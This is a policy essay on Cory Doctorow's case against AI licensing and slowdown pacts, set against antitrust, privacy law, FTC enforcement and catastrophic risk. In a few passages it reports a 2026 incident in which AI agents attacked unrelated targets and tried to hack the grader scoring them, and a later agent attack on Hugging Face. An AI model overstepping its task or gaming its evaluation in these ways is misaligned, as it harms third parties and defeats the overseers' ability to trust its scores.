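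Doctorow's suspicion still had some basis. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

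Even without an exemption, a law can have the economic effect Doctorow describes. The legislation Amodei outlined in November includes speed limits on self-improving AI. If Congress set such limits, every leading company could spend less on the race and know that its rivals were doing the same. But officials would control the limits and could tighten them against the companies' wishes.

A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models lets other developers catch up with the leaders, which a private truce among all developers wouldn't. Anthropic has said it worries about this because the least cautious developers might benefit most. Such a limit therefore protects the leading companies for long only if something also holds back the developers behind them, which is why the ban on open-weight models matters so much to Doctorow's argument.

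### Chinese models and the missing ban

Doctorow puts the best Chinese open-weight models "a mere four months" behind the American frontier, relying on an Ars Technica report from September 2026. A lag of some months is about right, but the exact figure depends on which tests one uses. He also says customers can run these models on "modest, low-powered computers", but the strongest ones generally need expensive servers, and the versions that fit on an ordinary laptop are weaker. Businesses can rent servers, however, so the models can still put downward pressure on prices.

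He adds that customers who distrust a Chinese model can transfer its abilities to another one by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If Chinese developers have themselves been distilling American models, as American companies complain, then a slowdown in America would also deprive them of better models to learn from.

There is little evidence that the companies sought a ban on open weights. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, lists "open-source restrictions" as the first pillar of Amodei's plan, but the proposal it describes would let the federal government block any frontier model, open or closed, that fails independent safety tests. Like a revocable licence, this rule would probably burden open models more. That is a serious consequence, but Doctorow's argument depends on a ban on Chinese models in particular, including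 those that would pass the tests.

Amodei does want the United States to keep its export controls against China. Anthropic would benefit if those controls slowed its Chinese competitors, so his support for them is better evidence for Doctorow's suspicion than the supposed ban.

In 2023 Doctorow doubted that "open" AI does much for competition. A published model doesn't give a small company the computers and data to train the next one, and a few giants own most of those. His 2026 argument relies on open-weight models to threaten the same giants. The two positions are compatible if open models mainly limit what the leaders can charge, while large companies still do the training. In that case, though, the competition that a ban would destroy comes mostly from other large companies, many of them Chinese, and much less from the small newcomers he usually defends.

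### Motive and danger

Doctorow can be right about what AI companies would gain from a slowdown and still be wrong about the risk. Suppose a manufacturer of fire doors lobbies for a stricter fire code. It will make money if the code passes, which is a good reason to have someone else write it. But the manufacturer's motive doesn't affect how often buildings burn down.

People who would gain much less from a truce also want limits. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now helps run the research organisation LawZero, wrote an open letter asking staff at the frontier companies to consider leaving (Scott, 2026, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*). Some researchers have resigned from the labs and issued warnings. Bengio has an interest too, since LawZero is working on a different approach to AI, but losing their best researchers would hurt the incumbents, so his letter is hardly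 an attempt to protect them.

Doctorow is confident that the danger is imaginary because of how he thinks the technology works. In the moratorium post he calls a language model a "word-guessing program". The following month, in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he explained this more carefully by comparing language models with older chess software, whose programmers built in a board, pieces and rules. A language model has only statistical relationships between moves in its training data, he said, so it sometimes puts a piece on a square where it already has one.

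Mistakes like this show that a model can lack knowledge that any beginner has, but they don't limit what it can do elsewhere. In the 2026 incident that alarmed Amodei, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Amodei had commercial reasons to dwell on this, but he also conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. It has also found that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, as Felstead noted in June 2026.

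This undermines the inference from "it only guesses words" to "it can't be dangerous", though it doesn't show that an AI takeover is likely. Doctorow tends to present the fear as a belief that a chatbot will become conscious, but the agents in that incident didn't have to be conscious to break into other people's computers. As a materialist, he accepts in *The real AI fight* that people might one day build something with a mind, but he considers the question less urgent than present harms. That position was easier to defend in 2023, before agents like these existed.

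A person can also take the danger seriously and still oppose the pact. Nick Rowley, the lead attorney for the subscribers suing the AI companies, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between those companies control its safety.

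## What would he use in place of licences?

Doctorow wants governments to control AI companies with laws that apply to every business, and to keep the companies small enough for those laws to work. He most recently explained how these fit together in *Regulating, fast and slow* (4 December 2026). Its main example is online privacy so, again, applying it to AI takes some inference.

### Slow regulators and fast competitors

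A regulator can demand a company's records, seek criminal penalties for its executives and, where the law allows, fine it all the money it has. But Doctorow points out that a regulator has only the powers a statute gives it and collects nothing until the company has exhausted every appeal. A competitor can take only the customers and workers who choose to leave, but it can start immediately and the company has no way to appeal.

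Doctorow thinks competition and regulation depend on each other. If regulators don't enforce competition law, a dominant company buys its rivals or shuts them out with exclusive deals. A company without rivals can afford more lawyers than the government and can drag out a case until a friendlier president takes office. It can also capture its regulator more easily.

The privacy example goes roughly like this:

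1. Many people block ads and trackers in their web browser. Modifying an app to do the same is illegal, so app users have much less protection.
2. A government legalises privacy blockers for every device, whether or not the manufacturer approves.
3. New companies raise money and sell the blockers. Facebook and Google lose profits as soon as customers install them, years before a court would have made them pay a fine.
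4. The two giants then have less money to spend on fighting a privacy law, so legislators can pass one more easily.

Something like the third step has already happened. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Doctorow says 96% of iPhone owners refused Facebook permission. That figure seems to come from the first weeks, and later measurements found more people agreeing. But Facebook's owner, Meta, told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

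The fourth step is weaker, because a company of Meta's size can lose a lot of profit and still afford to lobby. Meta spent roughly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about the same as the year before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tracking earns a company $40 billion a year and blockers cut this to $10 billion. Spending $20 million, or even $200 million, to save the remaining $10 billion would still make sense. Doctorow's mechanism would work better if the blocker companies lobbied on the other side. But they would have a reason not to support a law that ended tracking, because it would also end the demand for blockers.

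### Four tools and how they might apply to AI

Merger control lets an agency go to court to stop one company from buying another, and a breakup undoes a purchase or splits a company later. Both are harder to use on AI developers than on ordinary companies, because big tech companies have often bought stakes in them and signed long contracts instead of buying them outright. Microsoft did this with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did it with Anthropic. An agency that looked only at full takeovers would miss these deals. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, raised this concern about AI, and it fits Doctorow's general theory.

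Structural separation bars a company that runs a marketplace or platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it. In June 2023 Doctorow used Amazon and online advertising as examples. Amazon runs a marketplace and sells its own goods there against other merchants. Google runs an advertising exchange while also acting for the advertisers who buy and the websites that sell.

For AI, the obvious platform is cloud computing, and Khan has again applied the idea more clearly than Doctorow. She told the economist Paul Krugman in July 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computers to AI developers and also have a stake in which models succeed (Krugman, 2026, *Lina Khan on AI and More*). A company that earns money from computing may also not want models to become more efficient. Khan conceded that owning several layers of an industry can have benefits. A company that designs chips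 and trains models on them can fit each to the other, and separation would remove that advantage.

Data portability is the right to take one's data to a rival service. In AI it could cover chat histories, stored preferences and the instructions a business has written for its agents. This is an inference, and on Doctorow's account portability isn't urgent while switching costs stay so low.

The tool Doctorow cares about most is interoperability without the incumbent's consent. *Capital formation* (Doctorow, 2026) describes how early technology companies took apart a dominant product to see how it worked, then sold add-ons that fixed its faults. Some went on to replace the incumbent. He blames section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 for ending this. People who break a digital lock face up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine under that section. American trade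 negotiators then spent 25 years persuading other countries to pass similar laws.

He makes the statute sound a little broader than it is. It covers only locks that control access to copyrighted works, its criminal penalties apply only to people who break those locks deliberately for profit, and it has a narrow exception for interoperability. But almost every device now contains copyrighted software, so a manufacturer can bring most products under the law by adding a lock.

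With a chatbot, a rival has no device to unlock, because the model runs on the developer's servers. The closest equivalent is distillation, which Doctorow mentioned in his moratorium post. A legal right to distil any model would follow from his general position, though this is also an inference. Such a right would make it harder for an incumbent to earn back the cost of training, and it could spread dangerous abilities to developers who copy them without the safeguards.

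Opening up products can also harm privacy. Null and Slover (2026), in *Digital Competition and Data Security Are Critical Complements, Not Rivals*, ask what happens if a platform encrypts its users' data but the outside company receiving it does not. They think legislators can solve such problems. Bamberger and Corren (2026) are more pessimistic, and find that most arguments for competition don't align with privacy and sometimes conflict with it. The legal scholar Ormerod, in *Disciplining Mechanisms*, adds that competitive pressure can push companies to exploit data, while privacy rules tend to help the largest firms. This is a problem for Doctorow, who wants both more competition and a strict privacy law.

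### The rules he does support

Doctorow wants a privacy law that ordinary people can enforce. In Pluralistic he asks for a private right of action, which would let individuals sue even when the government decides not to. The version of the law that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) favours would ban advertising based on people's online behaviour, require companies to collect no more data than they need and limit the use of private data to train generative AI.

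In an essay reposted as *Privacy first! Then - everything else!* (2023), Doctorow argued that a strong privacy law would deprive AI of some of its most harmful training data and protect people from discrimination in hiring, lending and renting. He wanted labour law to address the exploitation of workers. He has also supported mandatory competition between app stores, and would rather ban surveillance than make websites check their users' ages.

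Doctorow (2026), in *Formalities*, also supports the US Copyright Office's refusal to grant copyright in AI-generated work. Under this rule, anyone may copy and sell a picture that a chatbot made. A person can own a creative prompt or the sentences they rewrote, but not what the AI generated. A studio that wants to own its films therefore has a reason to keep employing people.

None of these rules requires a company to get permission before it builds or releases a model. They apply to both small and large companies, and a weak or captured agency can't block enforcement of the privacy law by refusing to act.

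### What the FTC did about AI under Khan

The FTC enforces both competition law and consumer protection. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", wording broad enough to cover technologies nobody had imagined when Congress wrote it.

Khan set out her position on AI in the New York Times in May 2023, the month of Altman's Senate hearing. *Khan: FTC stands ready to 'vigorously enforce' AI*, a notice by the privacy association IAPP, quotes her as saying that the agency would enforce its laws "even in this new market". The FTC later said more bluntly that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." It warned AI companies against deceiving users about data collection and quietly changing their terms of service. It also said a company might break the law by claiming that interoperability necessarily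 weakens privacy and security, an excuse Doctorow has attacked for years.

In January 2024 the agency ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. The staff report came out a year later, days before Khan's term as chair ended. The staff found that cloud companies had received rights to consult on or control some of their partners' decisions, a share of the partners' revenue, and commitments to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. They warned that such terms could make it harder to switch to another cloud provider and give the cloud companies access to sensitive information, but they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

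The enforcement cases concerned more ordinary harms. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system flagged innocent customers. In December 2023 the company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. Alvaro Bedoya, one of Khan's fellow commissioners, said in *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* that the case had received too little attention. The case was also slow, since Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020.

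In September 2024 the FTC announced five more cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The targets included a company selling "AI Lawyer" services, a tool that customers could use to write fake reviews, and schemes that promised easy money from online shops.

Doctorow often praised Khan during her term, and his organisation, EFF, saw her approach as an alternative to writing special rules for AI. EFF called her proposal to deal with AI's labour and privacy problems under section 5 "genuinely new and exciting". It asked the FTC to declare that a company breaks the law when its chatbot gives a customer false information. Companies would then have a reason to pay more for an accurate chatbot, and until someone invented one, they would keep people in jobs where mistakes do serious damage. This resembles Doctorow's pairing of regulators and competitors, because the regulator sets a penalty and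 the market rewards whoever can avoid it.

### What changed after January 2025

The Trump administration kept more of this than one might expect. It continued with Khan's revised merger guidelines and several major lawsuits, according to Chicago Booth, the business school that produces the podcast *Capitalisn't*. In September 2025, the FTC under Andrew Ferguson opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children (AP News, 2025). The agency still maintains that AI products are subject to section 5 (Reed Smith, *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, 2026).

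The administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). That December the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, the maker of the review-writing tool targeted in Operation AI Comply.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the statement treats hidden ideological steering of a model as a possible deception, but does not treat a chatbot's false answers as a violation in themselves. This is nearly the opposite of what EFF had requested under Khan. The FTC also argues in the proposal that section 5 overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict.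 EFF objected that companies would censor whatever the administration considered biased, and asked the agency to work on competition and real deception instead.

At the FTC, Khan and Ferguson used the same statute, and its broad wording let them read it in very different ways. This is a problem for Doctorow's preference for strong general regulators, because an agency with that much discretion can become a political instrument just as a licensing agency can. The private right of action in his privacy law is a partial safeguard, because it doesn't depend on who runs the FTC.

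Khan also told Krugman that there was "a very serious risk of capture", because the largest companies could use their access to the White House to obtain rules that favoured them over newer firms. She pointed to cities and states as a substitute, and cited New York City's new rule that cancelling a subscription must be as easy as starting one. A city can regulate subscriptions, but it would find it much harder to supervise the training of a frontier model.

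### How well has antitrust worked?

Two federal cases against technology giants give some idea of what a breakup strategy can achieve, and how quickly.

| | Google search | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | The Justice Department sued in October 2020 | The FTC sued in December 2020 |
| Ruling | August 2024: Google had an illegal monopoly | November 2025: the FTC failed to prove a current monopoly |
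| Result | September 2025: limits on contracts and some data sharing, but no breakup | Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp |

The government won the Google case but didn't get the breakup it wanted. Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying Apple and others for placement. He did extend the remedy to AI. Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app, and it must share some search data with qualified rivals, who could include AI developers. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued, which shows that a slow case can still adapt to a new product. But Khan said in July 2026 that Google was using Chrome and its search engine to promote its own AI services, and that its share of some AI markets had grown.

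The FTC lost the Meta case largely because the market had changed. The agency had let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg thought that TikTok and YouTube were serious competitors by the time he ruled. Blocking the purchases when they were proposed would have been far easier than proving, more than a decade later, that Meta still had a monopoly.

Defenders of antitrust can reply that a case may restrain a company long before it ends. Many of them believe Microsoft left the young Google alone partly because it had just been through an antitrust trial. That is plausible but hard to prove.

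Doctorow became less hopeful about curbing the technology giants. An EFF podcast episode with him had described recent antitrust actions as "a glimmer of hope", but in October 2025 he wrote in Pluralistic's *The internet was made for privacy* that attempts to tax, fine or break up the giants kept failing because the companies were already too powerful. He now thought it far more effective to ban harmful conduct before it makes anyone rich, and said an early ban on collecting and selling personal data would have prevented these monopolies from forming.

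This brings him closer to the supporters of licensing than he might like, because they also want to act before the damage occurs. Unlike a licence, a ban applies equally to everyone and leaves an agency with fewer favours to hand out.

### Catastrophic harm

Most of his remedies take effect after a company has harmed someone, or at least begun to sell something, so they have the same weakness as the lawsuits Hawley proposed in 2023. The privacy law would work in advance, but it controls personal data, and a model doesn't need personal data to help design a pathogen or break into a computer network.

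More competition could also make developers less careful. A developer that spends an extra three months on safety tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), one of Amodei's critics, agrees with his warning that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make serious harms worse.

Khan, however, thinks a lack of competition probably contributed to Boeing's safety failures after the government let it buy its last American rival in the 1990s. But airlines and passengers have strong reasons to avoid an aircraft that crashes. Competition is much worse at preventing harm to people who never bought the product.

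*'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions a 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents that preceded their better-known attack on Hugging Face. Both attacks happened during development, before the agents were on the market, so customers could not punish OpenAI by leaving, and interoperability would have made no difference. Laws against computer intrusion might apply, but only afterwards.

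Doctorow's one argument about what happens inside a company is in *Regulating, fast and slow*. He says that when a company fears losing its workers, those who want to do the right thing can win arguments about how to run it. This should apply well to AI, because developers compete fiercely for researchers. Yet some researchers resigned in 2026 and issued public warnings, which suggests that they weren't winning those arguments.

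Someone can share much of his diagnosis and still want an agency with powers designed for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame part of the present trouble on the government's failure to regulate the markets that AI depends on, such as cloud computing and app stores. But they think stretching old laws to cover new technologies adds to the problem, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

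Doctorow's fullest reply on catastrophic risk is *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, April 2026). He wrote it after appearing with Bengio at a lecture in Montreal, where Bengio had argued that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because believing risks little and might bring an infinite reward. He asked how anyone would know when they had lost the bet, since the world had already spent $1.4 trillion trying to create superintelligence and its promoters could always ask for more.

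This is a good objection to investors but a poor one to Bengio, because the $1.4 trillion went mostly on building AI and he was arguing for protection against it. Pascal's wager also relies on an infinite reward to outweigh even a tiny probability, and Bengio doesn't think the probability is tiny.

Doctorow then offered a bargain to people who fear AI. He considers corporations to be artificial life forms that have already escaped human control. He proposed that these people first help him defeat corporations, partly by building open and auditable software that any country can use. Those trying to create a superintelligence might then lack the means to do it. If the danger remained, he would help fight it.

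This argument has some merit, since few organisations can raise the money to train frontier models. But he has no known answer to the attacks that took place during development, or to the worry that competition makes developers careless. The bargain also depends on having enough time to deal with the corporations first, and the Google and Meta cases each took about five years without breaking up either company.
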